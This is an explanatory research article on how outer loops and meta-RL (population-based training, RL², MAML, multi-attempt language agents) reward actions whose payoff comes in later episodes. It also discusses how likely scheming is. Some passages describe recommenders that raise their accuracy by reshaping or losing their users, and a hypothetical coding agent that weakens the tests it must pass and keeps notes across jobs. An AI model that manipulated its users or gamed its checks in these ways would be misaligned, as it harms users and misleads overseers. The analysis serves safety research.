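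If the previous move had been cooperation half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But the previous move depends on the learner's own habits. A learner that mostly cooperates usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. When it defects for a while, it usually defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. These common cases count more in its averages than the rare ones, so cooperating can look about as good as defecting.

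Such a learner alternates between cooperating and defecting. While it cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the learner switches to defecting. The first defection after the switch earns 1/2, but each one after that earns −1/2, and the average falls until the learner goes back to cooperating.

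This happened in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs, both averages stayed near −0.07, and in the examples the paper shows, the learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. In the other runs, the learner settled on defecting, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. These are close to the −0.45 and −0.95 that the payoffs imply for a learner that defects on 19 of every 20 steps.

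To get cooperation started, the researchers gave each learner an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row and received −1/2, which made defecting look bad from the outset. They also fixed the starting state as cooperation. Without this kind of start, the learner always ended up defecting. Once established, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000, but the researchers didn't prove that it would last forever.

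The result is a reason not to infer an agent's incentives from its discount, but the special start makes it weak evidence about how often Q-learning would behave this way in practice. The theory is stronger for a related two-player game. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified broad conditions under which Q-learners playing against themselves learn to cooperate using a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Pavlov depends on the last round, so a learner that observes nothing can't use it, and the proof doesn't cover the game here.

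### The simulated news site

The paper's third experiment returns to the news site whose recommender can change its users. Twenty recommenders trained side by side, each with its own copy of the site. All the copies started with the same users, but the users changed differently as the recommenders showed them different articles. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. It tuned no hyperparameters, so any effect it had must have come from copying weights. The researchers ran 20 trials with this outer loop and 20 without it, using the same random seeds.

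The recommenders became accurate sooner with the outer loop. The mix of users and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole audience.

Better recommenders might change their users more just because they are better, so the researchers also compared the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. Users changed less with the outer loop than with ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

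This comparison doesn't fully settle the question, because the changes partly determine accuracy. A recommender can reach 70% by learning about its users or by losing the ones who are hard to predict. If the outer loop favours the second route, we'd expect the observed pattern. But the experiment doesn't show what a recommender would have scored with its original users, so we can't separate its skill from the effect of its audience.

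The pattern also depended on the types of user being about equally common at the start and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests did. In the main runs, the rate for the mix of users was ten times the rate for interests. The researchers suspect that if interests change too fast, the recommender has to keep relearning its task and the outer loop has nothing stable to exploit.

### From toy problems to current training

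All three experiments make it easy for this kind of incentive to appear. The game and the guessing task have only one or two parameters to learn, and each step directly affects the next. The researchers say they wrote the news site simulation so that users would change. The experiments show that adding an outer loop can change what a learner does while its loss or reward stays the same. They don't measure how large the effect would be in a big network with thousands of other things to learn. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has published code for replicating parts of the repeated-choice experiment, but running it would only test the same small game again.

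In the original use of population-based training, agents had fewer opportunities to shape their later inputs. A game level restarts with every episode, so an agent can't leave itself an easier maze, but its learning carries over. An agent that spends an episode exploring may lose points but collect more useful experience, and so have better weights when the outer loop compares scores. The outer loop then rewards the agent for shaping its training data, which designers generally want.

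Population-based training is still used for agents that play games or control robots. It is fairly new for language models, where Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write that it has seen little use. Their paper, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, describes one of the first systematic tests. They trained eight copies of a model at a time on puzzles, mathematics, programming and office-type tasks with automatically checkable answers. Because scores on small test sets are noisy, the outer loop replaced a model only when it was well behind the best one.

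On a set of logic puzzles with well-tuned settings, the population of eight models averaged 77.6% towards the end of training, compared with 75.4% for eight models trained independently. With poorly chosen settings, the population averaged 76.4% and the independent models 40.9%. Copying the better models without changing any settings gave 70.1%. As in the earlier work on games, much of the benefit came from selecting weights.

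Xu and colleagues scored the models on separate validation problems, which a model can't make easier through anything it did earlier in training. Selection therefore can't reward the kind of inherited state that mattered on the news site. Selection can still favour a model that gives up some training reward to get better practice.

The situation would be different if a company scored its models on user satisfaction and each model kept the same users from one round to the next. A model could then score well because it had taught its users to ask simpler questions, or because its demanding users had left. Eight models are far fewer than the hundreds of learners in the populations that cooperated most, but a persistent advantage could still decide which of the eight survive.

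### Reflexes, planning and persistence

It isn't clear what sort of model would result if an outer loop did select for shaping later inputs in a capable model, and researchers who discuss AI safety online disagree about it. Suppose the outer loop repeatedly copies the recommenders that end each month with the best predictions. Some expect this to produce recommenders that aim for long-run accuracy and plan accordingly. Others object that the outer loop only preserves whatever behaviour went with high scores in the past. It might produce a recommender that habitually shows annoying articles to erratic readers without representing how this affects the audience.

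Those who expect selection to favor planners point out that a planner can work out an action's effects before trying it. A learner that relies on habit has to wait for selection to remove habits that no longer work, so it should lose to the planner when conditions change. Go programs that search ahead have beaten those that don't. Objectors answer that this advantage depends on accurate predictions. A planner picks the action it rates highest, which is often one it overrates, and planning takes computing power that the learner could have used for something else.

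The learners in the repeated-choice game had one parameter and observed nothing, so they couldn't plan, yet they gave up reward on one step for more on the next. Selection can evidently produce this behaviour without planning. The game doesn't show whether selection would lead to planning in a learner capable of it. Whether a learner plans would matter when circumstances change. If the news site began assigning readers at random, annoying erratic readers would no longer increase later reward, and selection would stop maintaining the habit. A planner might look for another way to make its readers predictable.

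A more general argument is that a policy can last through a long training process only if it also does well in the later episodes, since training would otherwise change it. We might therefore expect training to favour policies whose actions lead to high reward in future episodes, because those actions help the policy persist. If this were true of training in general, per-episode myopia would be unstable under any algorithm.

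The argument depends on a mechanism that selects for what improves later results. Population-based training has such a mechanism because it keeps or discards whole learners based on their current performance. Plain REINFORCE with a discount of 0 lacks one, so cooperation disappears in the repeated-choice game no matter how much it would have helped later.

### Researchers' tuning as an outer loop

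Machine learning researchers also act as an informal outer loop when they try different algorithms and settings, keep the ones that give the best results and build on them in the next project. They jokingly call this "grad student descent". If their measure of success covers many episodes, their choices could favour training set-ups that produce far-sighted behaviour, even though each set-up uses only per-episode rewards.

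Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that this possibility adds a layer of selection, as does the tendency of models that spread well to become more common. But he thinks such pressures will generally be so weak compared with gradient descent that we can ignore them when estimating how likely a model is to scheme.

A rough calculation supports the view that selection among training runs is too weak to build an elaborate strategy when gradient descent steadily pushes against it. Picking the best of 1,000 runs provides at most about ten bits of information, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network thousands of times.

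Population-based training also differs from tuning by hand in that it selects the weights themselves, and does so many times within one run. According to Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, these two features give it unusual control over the learners. A researcher who picks a learning rate and then trains a new network from scratch passes on no behaviour from the old one. Far-sighted behaviour could spread through hand tuning only if the chosen settings produced it anew in each network.

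Carlsmith's reasoning is less convincing when gradient descent does not favor one model over another. If two models earn equal reward in every episode but one leaves its users easier to please, even a single choice between them can determine which is kept. Developers sometimes make choices between sets of weights. For example, they may save several versions of a network, observe each with real users for a few weeks, and continue training from the most successful one. This resembles one round of population-based training with a long interval before selection, and users' reactions to each version will reflect any effect it has had on them during those weeks.

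This selection would become stronger with more rounds, which could happen if, for example, AI systems ran the experiments. Xu and colleagues suggest letting a language model decide which learners to copy and what to change, including the instructions and software around a model as well as its numerical settings. Their first results were fragile and depended heavily on which model made the decisions and how they prompted it.

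## Recurrent agents whose memory lasts across episodes

RL², a method from Duan and colleagues, deliberately rewards an agent for how its actions affect later episodes, which population-based training can do unintentionally. It trains a recurrent network to collect as much reward as possible over a whole trial of several episodes, so the agent's actions in one episode get credit for what it earns in the next. This is meant to teach the agent to explore a new task first and then use what it found.

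### How RL² works

A trial in RL² goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a task at random, such as a maze with a hidden target, and clears the hidden state.
2. At every step, the network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward for that action, and a termination flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise.
3. The network updates its hidden state and chooses an action.
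4. When an episode ends, the agent goes back to a starting state in the same task and keeps its hidden state.
5. After a fixed number of episodes the trial ends, and the next one begins with a new task and an empty hidden state.

The agent jumps back to the start between episodes, and without the flag, this jump would look like a result of its last move.

Once it has collected a batch of trials, the outer loop updates the weights with a policy gradient method. It tries to maximise

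$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{k}\,r_k\right]$$

where k counts steps from the start of the trial and K is the number of steps in all its episodes together. The average runs over tasks as well as over the agent's random choices. Since k doesn't restart when an episode ends, an action's return includes every later reward in the trial.

In Carlsmith's terms, the trial is therefore the incentivized episode. RL² lacks per-episode myopia by design, but it doesn't credit actions for rewards that come after the trial ends. Nothing carries over between trials, because each one starts with an empty hidden state and a task that doesn't depend on the previous one. This also rules out the effect that let population-based training favour cooperators when its interval was one step, since no agent begins a trial in a state that its own past behaviour improved.

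Discounting still weakens credit over many steps. Duan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. In their small mazes, a successful first episode took about 52 steps and a second about 39, so the reward for reaching the target the second time was discounted to about 40% of its value at the agent's first move.

### A pull that loses now and pays later

Suppose an agent plays a slot machine with two arms for a trial of two episodes, with one pull per episode. The safe arm always pays 0.6. The other arm always pays 1 on half of the machines and always pays nothing on the rest. The agent can find out which kind of machine it has only by pulling that arm.

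| Strategy | Average reward, episode 1 | Average reward, episode 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arm twice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Unknown arm, then whichever arm is better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Unknown arm, then safe arm because memory was wiped | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The 0.8 is the average of two equally likely cases. Either the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 and the agent pulls it again, or the agent goes back to the safe arm for 0.6. Trying the unknown arm lowers the expected reward by 0.1 in the first episode and raises it by 0.2 in the second. Exploring therefore gives a higher expected return over the trial, but an update that counted only the first episode would favour the safe arm. If the second reward counts γ times as much as the first, exploring is better when γ is above 1/2, the same threshold as for cooperating in the repeated-choice game.

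The last row shows that the benefit depends entirely on memory, unlike in the repeated-choice game, where an agent that remembers nothing can still benefit from its earlier move.

In a trial of n episodes, exploring first earns 0.2(n − 1) − 0.1 more than always taking the safe arm. The difference is 1.7 for ten episodes and −0.1 for one. An agent that tracks how much of the trial remains should therefore explore early and stop exploring towards the end.

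This way of solving the problem is called Bayes-adaptive. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for each task it might be facing, and updates it after every observation. In the example, let b be the probability that the unknown arm pays. It starts at 1/2 and becomes 1 or 0 after one pull of that arm. With one pull left, the best average reward is V₁(b) = max(0.6, b). With two pulls left, it is

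$$V_2(\tfrac12)=\max\left\{0.6+V_1(\tfrac12),\;\; \tfrac12+\tfrac12V_1(1)+\tfrac12V_1(0)\right\}=\max\{1.2,\;1.3\}$$

The belief acts as part of the state, so a pull that improves it is a good move in one long decision problem. Duan and colleagues trace this idea to "dual control", which the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum described in 1960, where a controller steers both a system and its own estimate of that system. Feldbaum pointed out that one could in principle compute the best policy exactly, but that this is usually impractical. RL² instead trains a network to approximate that policy.

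### What RL² agents learned

In the 2016 results, the approach worked well on short trials but less well on long ones. On slot machines with ten arms and a hundred pulls, RL² agents earned an average of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agents averaged 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index.

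To find the cause of that gap, the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index. This network did as well as the index, so the architecture could represent a good strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it. The discount may have contributed. At 0.99 per pull, a reward 300 pulls away counts for only about 5% of its value, which gives the agent little reason to explore for rewards late in the trial.

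The maze experiments tested whether agents would search for a target in one episode and remember its location in the next. Each trial had two episodes in the same maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a small penalty for every step. In the best training run, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second path was at least as short as the first. The agents sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. When the researchers let the agents continue to a fifth episode, further than they had gone in training, paths stayed at around 43 steps.

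The researchers also tried networks that reset part of the hidden state at each episode boundary, and found no improvement. The objective still covered the whole trial, so any memory that was not reset could carry what the agent had learned into the next episode.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, investigated what this memory contains by replacing it. They wiped an agent's hidden state after every episode and, from the second episode on, told the agent which task it was in. If the hidden state of an RL² agent is mainly a belief about the task, this agent should behave like an RL² agent that keeps its hidden state.

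They did in both of the simple environments Alver and Precup tried. In one, a slot machine, one arm always paid 1 and the other never paid. Both agents averaged 9.5 over ten pulls, which is the best possible average because the first pull is a guess. In the other environment, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor, and both agents searched for it in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second. The result also helps explain some failures of RL². For example, agents that had practised only walking forwards in a simulated ant's body couldn't walk backwards, presumably because walking backwards wasn't among the tasks they had learned to recognise.

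But neither environment required the agent to give up reward to learn its task. The first pull revealed the task whichever arm the agent chose, and searching the corridor was also the best way to earn the first reward. On the machine with the safe arm, an agent that will be told its task anyway should take the safe 0.6 first and then average 0.8, for a total of 1.4, whereas an RL² agent has to pull the unknown arm to learn its task. Telling an agent its task therefore supplies the information its memory would have held, but removes its incentive to explore.

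### Leaving early rewards out of the return

RL² counts the cost of exploring as well as its benefit. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a variant, E-RL², that ignores the cost. The designer marks some early episodes of each trial as exploration, and the return for an action at step k becomes

$$G_k=\sum_{j\ge k}\gamma^{j}\,\chi_j\,r_j$$

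where χ is 0 during exploration episodes and 1 afterwards. The network still receives the early rewards as inputs, so it can learn from them, but they don't affect how the outer loop judges its actions.

On the machine with the safe arm, the first pull now matters only through its effect on the second episode, where the average reward is 0.8 after exploring and 0.6 after pulling the safe arm. Training would therefore favor the unknown arm even if the first pull of it lost 100 points, whereas RL² would favor the safe arm in that case because it also counts reward from the first episode.

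Stadie and colleagues tested the idea in Krazy World, a grid whose rules change from task to task. Some squares give reward, some kill the agent, and others are impassable without a key. The colours that mark them also change, so the agent must learn what each colour means. The RL² agents tended to find one rewarding square and then stop exploring. E-RL²'s performance varied a lot early in training, but it ended with the highest score of the four methods compared. In a separate set of mazes, E-RL² solved many that RL² solved only occasionally.

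However, the test suited E-RL². Each agent had three episodes to explore, and the researchers scored it only on the fourth and fifth, so an RL² agent that had learned to earn reward from the start got no credit for the reward it earned in the first three.

### How maximising total reward can block exploration

An RL² agent may fail to explore even when exploring would raise its total reward. Norman and Clune (2024) explain why in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. At the start of training, an agent can't yet use information well, so exploring only lowers its reward. The outer loop then trains the agent to explore less, which leaves it with little information to practise using.

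In the two-armed machine example, suppose the agent makes the best choice on its second pull a fraction q of the time and otherwise picks an arm at random. Exploring first still reduces the first reward by 0.1, but now raises the second by only 0.2q, so it lowers the total reward when q is below 1/2. An untrained agent has a q near 0, so it falls into the trap of learning to take the safe arm.

Norman and Clune built a larger version in which one arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the others averaged 0, though the best of them gave far more. RL² agents averaged a total reward of 56 over a hundred pulls. In four of five training runs, they pulled the sure arm every time and got exactly 50. When the researchers cut the sure arm's reward to 0, RL² agents explored and did well, although this version offered strictly less reward. This is good evidence that the agents had failed to explore because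 exploring meant giving up reward.

The same thing happened in a set of mazes with three possible treasures. Each treasure had a 30% chance of being worth 1 point and was otherwise worth −1, so a first visit loses 0.4 on average. But the maze stays the same for four episodes, so an agent can return to a good first treasure three more times. This adds 0.9 on average (30% of 3 points), for a total of 0.5. Trying a second treasure after a bad first one raises the total to 0.64. The RL² agents learned to spin on the spot and scored 0, as did agents trained with VariBAD, a method that learns an explicit belief about the task and a policy that uses it.

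Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to maximize reward in a single episode, given a record of earlier exploration. The explore policy gets no credit for its own rewards. Instead, training reinforces an exploratory episode when the exploit policy then does better than before. After training, the researchers use total reward to choose how many episodes to explore before switching to the exploit policy. First-Explore scored 127.7 on the slot machines and 0.47 in the mazes. It also beat RL² on the slot machines that required no sacrifice, so part of its lead has other causes.

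When exploring and exploiting are split between two policies, the exploit policy is trained only on reward from its own episode, and the explore policy only on reward from the next exploit episode. The explore policy therefore doesn't learn to explore now in order to explore better later.

The stuck RL² agents had an incentive to explore, but it was hidden from them by Krueger and colleagues' definition, even though their return included the benefits of exploring. Norman and Clune report that longer training didn't help. They also note that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team said its agent always maximised reward in the current episode, despite training on whole trials. So an agent that never gives up immediate reward for later reward may not have discovered that doing so would increase its total reward. Starting its training with tasks where information is easy to get and use might change its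 behaviour under the same objective.

### Language models with several attempts

A language model can follow the same design without a recurrent network. Its memory can be a record of earlier attempts, or a written reflection on them, included in its context (the text it reads before producing more). The model's weights stay fixed while it adapts.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in this way. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task, stopping once the model succeeds. Each attempt starts from the same initial state. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection covering what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. An action's return is the reward of its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the reward of the next attempt and 0.36 times the reward of the one after that.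 The reflection gets credit for the reward of the attempt that follows it.

The table gives the percentage of tasks LaMer solved within one, two or three attempts, and the results of GiGPO, the best of the methods trained on single attempts.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
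| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Webshop, simulated online shopping | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |

These percentages can only rise with more attempts, so a sacrifice of early success would appear in the first column. LaMer did worse there on MineSweeper and Webshop, where the agent has to discover hidden information, and slightly better on Sokoban, where it can see everything from the start. The LaMer objective does favour trading early success for later success. If we count each success as 1 and weight the attempts by 1, 0.6 and 0.36, LaMer scores 60.4 on MineSweeper and GiGPO scores 53.8.

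Exploration may not explain the whole loss, because LaMer also trained on fewer first attempts. The researchers gave both methods the same total number of attempts, but for each task in an update, GiGPO trained on 24 first attempts and LaMer on only 8.

A discount of 0.6 per attempt gave the best final results on Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper benefited from 0.9. Keeping only the written reflections in the context worked better than also keeping the full record of past attempts (80.5% versus 74.4% on MineSweeper). Training took about twice as long as with GiGPO because attempts in a trial must run one after another.

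Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the discount in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They rewarded a model for the number of successes in three episodes, all weighted equally. Every action got the same credit, so even a move in the third episode got credit for a success in the first. They trained on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested on two others. In the third episode, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% for a model trained on single episodes. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the figures were 59% and 21%. Because both games were new to the models, these results are better evidence of a general ability to learn from experience than results on the training games.

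Lin and colleagues also compared models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained in this way. Larger models gained most in the third episode and little in the first, where the largest could do worse than a smaller one. The researchers suggest that larger models may spend more of the first episode gathering information. But for this comparison they also picked the version of each model that did best in the third episode, and that selection alone could produce a weak first episode.

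Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, move nearly all the credit to the end. They reward each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the scores of three attempts, the total is

$$R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$$

and only the last attempt counts. This doesn't reward failing on purpose, since whatever a low first score adds to the second reward it takes away from the first. The researchers write that the policy has no incentive to maximise reward in the first two episodes. That is exactly true only without a discount. Their experiments weighted each later attempt by 0.6, so for an action in the first attempt, R₁ counts once in full and once at −0.6. That leaves a weight of 0.4, if we ignore the discount within attempts.

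Before that discount, the weights for an action in the first attempt are:

| Training | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, an action may reduce the reward from the first attempt by up to 0.6 times what it adds to the reward from the second. In the last row, it may reduce the reward from the first attempt by any amount.

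On Sokoban, the method of Yang and colleagues rose from 40.6% to 77.3% over repeated attempts, compared with 71.9% for GiGPO and 68.8% for LaMer. On Webshop it reached 100%. Yang and colleagues measured LaMer at 70.3% on Webshop, while its developers reported 89.1%, so these comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. The model also played tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker against opponents whose fixed strategies it could not influence. It learned to spot their weaknesses in early games and exploit them in later ones.

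*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the approach to agents that look up answers to questions. The agents make their attempts in sequence partly because independently sampled answers may all contain the same mistake.

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) instead separates acting from reflecting. An actor with fixed weights attempts the tasks. A second model, the reflector, reads the results and writes new instructions. Training scores these instructions by having the actor repeat the same tasks with them. The reflector gets credit for later success, but the actor can't learn to sacrifice an early attempt because its weights are fixed.

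The same approach is also being developed outside language models. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control simulated robots and navigate mazes. The agent's detailed memory resets every episode, but the agent keeps a short summary of each episode until the trial ends. The outer loop assigns credit across the whole trial as one continuous run, so clearing the detailed memory doesn't restore per-episode myopia. In mazes with a reward only at the goal, the agent visited 45% of the accessible area, compared with 25% and 33% for two earlier methods, and it needed about half as many steps per episode.

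### When the environment doesn't reset

Jiang et al., Lin et al. and Najar et al. all restart the environment before each attempt, so an agent can prepare for the next attempt only by learning. In Feldbaum's terms, it carries forward its estimate of the system but not the system's state. A user or a code base doesn't restart, so the state carries over too, and the same return rewards the agent for changing either one.

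Suppose a coding agent gets three jobs in one code base, and training weights the next job by 0.6. In the first job, the agent spends time building a testing tool. This lowers its chance of finishing that job by 10 percentage points and raises its chance of finishing the second by 20. The later gain counts as 12 points, so training favours building the tool. Training would equally favour weakening the tests that all three jobs have to pass, if that had the same effect on the agent's scores.

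Clearing the agent's context between jobs wouldn't remove its memory either, because it could write notes in a file and read them in the next job. If the credit window spans both jobs, training would reward it for doing so.

Harm from exploration also lasts when nothing resets. A wrong order in Webshop only spoils one attempt, but a wrong order in a real shop costs the user money. Training that gives early attempts little or no weight does little to discourage damage in them. Norman and Clune raise this problem for First-Explore, whose explore policy ignores penalties. A robot chef trying a new recipe might endanger people or wreck the kitchen even though its rewards penalise such accidents. They suggest penalising unsafe actions directly while training the explore policy.

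None of these experiments shows whether a model that has learned to use early attempts to gather information would also use them to change its users. Training with resets never rewards a model for changing its users. Najar and colleagues leave environments that change over time to future work.

A persistent environment also continues after the trial ends. A policy gradient gives no credit for anything that happens after the last job in a trial, so it doesn't train an agent to give up reward in one trial to get more in the next. It also gives the agent no incentive to leave the code in good order at the end of that job, even though somebody else will have to work with it.

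## Which parts of an early episode get credit for a later one

When an RL² agent tries an unfamiliar arm of a slot machine, both pulling the arm and storing the result in its network's hidden state help it later. Training credits the pull and the storage through different calculations, and some algorithms perform only one of them, occasionally by mistake. Which early behaviour gets reinforced therefore depends on the calculations the algorithm performs, even when the outer loop evaluates a whole trial.

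### Credit for actions and credit for memory

Take the machine whose safe arm always pays 0.6 and whose unknown arm always pays either 1 or nothing. Let d be the probability that the agent tries the unknown arm in the first episode, and let w be the probability that it then uses what it found, taking the safe arm otherwise. Trying the arm costs 0.1 on average in the first episode. If the agent uses the result, it gains 0.2 in the second. The expected total is

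$$1.2-0.1d+0.2\,dw$$

The derivative of this total with respect to d is −0.1 + 0.2w, where the 0.2w term is credit from the later episode for the pull. The derivative with respect to w is 0.2d, which is credit for storing the result and reading it back.

A training algorithm has to estimate these rates from samples. The agent picks its arm at random, so the algorithm can't differentiate through the pull itself. It multiplies the later reward by the direction that makes the recorded pull more likely, as REINFORCE does. The hidden state, by contrast, is a smooth function of the weights, so ordinary calculus works backwards through it. In general, if the agent samples x with probability p and the result f depends on both x and the weights θ, then

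$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(x,\theta)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta)\big]$$

The score-function term changes how often the agent does x, and the pathwise term changes what happens after the agent does x.

If an algorithm drops the score-function term across the episode boundary, only the −0.1 affects d, so the agent gradually stops trying the unknown arm. The agent still learns to use what it finds, at a rate of 0.2d, which shrinks as d does.

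### What MAML's outer loop rewards

In MAML, the carry-over between episodes is a change in the weights. One trial goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a task and gives the agent the starting weights θ.
2. The agent plays some episodes. Call this early data τ̄.
3. The inner loop takes a policy gradient step on that data, which produces adapted weights U(θ, τ̄).
4. The agent plays more episodes in the same task with the adapted weights. Call these τ.
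5. The outer loop changes θ so as to raise the return R(τ) of the later episodes, and discards the adapted weights.

Stadie and colleagues write the objective as an average over both sets of data:

$$J(\theta)=\int \pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\left[\int \pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,d\tau\right]d\bar\tau$$

Here π(τ) is the probability that a policy produces the data τ. The starting weights appear twice, once in the probability of the early data and once inside the update. The product rule therefore gives two terms. Since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, both become averages that an algorithm can estimate from samples:

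$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\big]$$

The first term treats the early data as fixed. It makes successful later actions more likely, and it backpropagates through the inner step to adjust the starting weights so that the step would have improved the policy more. The second term reinforces the early actions according to the later return.

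MAML's usual estimator computes only the first term. An agent trained with it learns to adapt well to whatever data it collects, but it gets no credit for collecting useful data. Stadie and colleagues restored the second term, expecting it to encourage exploration, and called the result E-MAML.

The early return R(τ̄) appears in the two terms only as the signal for the inner step. So E-MAML, like the same team's E-RL², places no limit on how much reward the agent may give up in its early episodes.

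### Why the term went missing

Stadie and colleagues present the missing credit for early actions as a property of MAML's objective, but *ProMP* (Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues, 2018) attributes it to the code. In MAML's theory, the inner step follows the exact gradient of the expected return. That gradient depends on how often the agent would take each action, so the theory includes credit for early actions. The original code omitted this credit when it differentiated the inner step.

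A small case shows how. Suppose one action pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and the agent takes the paying action with probability p = 0.1, set by a single parameter θ. The expected return is p, and its gradient is p(1 − p). To see how the inner step changes with θ, we differentiate again and get

$$p(1-p)(1-2p)=0.072$$

The true second derivative is positive because an agent that takes the rewarded action more often has more success to learn from. Standard automatic differentiation software treats the recorded actions as fixed and returns −p²(1 − p) = −0.009 instead. With an inner learning rate of 10, a small increase in θ moves the adapted parameter by 1.72 times as much, but the software computes 0.91. Ordinary policy gradient training would never expose this error because it uses only the first derivative, which the software gets right.

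In Krueger and colleagues' terms, MAML's objective contained an incentive to explore, but the program hid it from the agent. Nobody intended this, and anyone who later corrected the derivative to make training more accurate would also reveal the incentive.

Dropping the term doesn't give MAML per-episode myopia, because the starting weights still get credit for later reward through the inner step. Suppose 80% of tasks reward going left and 20% reward going right, with one move per episode. Keep the inner learning rate of 10, and assume that the inner loop has enough data for an almost exact step. An agent that starts out going left 90% of the time does well at first but adapts poorly when the task rewards going right. If the outer loop starts from there, it moves the agent as follows:

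| Starting policy | First reward | Reward after the inner step |
|---|---|---|
| Left 90% of the time | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Left 58%, where the full gradient settles | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Left 43%, where the shortened gradient settles | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Both versions give up more early reward than they gain later, because the outer loop doesn't count the reward in the first column. The shortened gradient gives the agent's early moves no direct credit for later reward, but it still changes those moves by changing the weights that produce them.

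### Crediting the early actions that helped

E-MAML credits every early episode for the return that follows, even episodes that were irrelevant to it. If the agent plays twenty early episodes and only one reaches the goal, all twenty get credit. Over many trials the credit given to irrelevant episodes averages out, but it makes each update noisier.

Rothfuss and colleagues keep the structure of the inner step instead. Let g₁ be the direction in which the early data moved the weights, and let g₂ be the direction that would have raised the later return. Their second term is

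$$\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\;(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

where α is the inner learning rate. Early data gets more credit when it produced a large step, and when the step pointed the way that later proved useful. If the step pointed the wrong way, the credit is negative, even if the later episodes went well for other reasons.

This also limits what the agent can get credit for. Without a baseline, an early episode that earns no reward produces no inner step, so g₁ and the credit are both zero. A MAML agent learns only from reward, so it learns nothing from finding an empty corner, whereas an RL² agent can store that fact in its hidden state. ProMP's formula accounts for this limit, but E-MAML's can still give the episode credit.

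DiCE estimates the missing derivative without bias by tracking how every earlier choice in an episode affected the probability of each reward, but its estimates are very noisy. Rothfuss and colleagues propose a simpler estimator, low variance curvature (LVC), which leaves out how a change in the weights affects the value of the agent's earlier moves by altering its later ones in the same episode. This makes LVC slightly biased, although under certain conditions the bias disappears near a local optimum. In their measurements, the spread of DiCE's gradients was on average 60% larger than LVC's, and agents trained with DiCE learned more slowly. ProMP combines LVC with limits on how far the policies may move in one update.

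### Did the extra credit produce exploration?

The clearest test used a flat area with the goal in one of four corners, and the agent earned reward only near the goal. Agents trained with MAML's original code didn't learn to search and failed the task. E-MAML agents wandered along long random paths and, after adapting, slightly missed the goal. Agents trained with LVC visited all four corners and then went to the right one. We'd expect this order if MAML's original code gives early actions no credit, E-MAML credits them as a batch, and LVC credits each one individually. But the test used one simple environment, and the researchers compared plotted paths.

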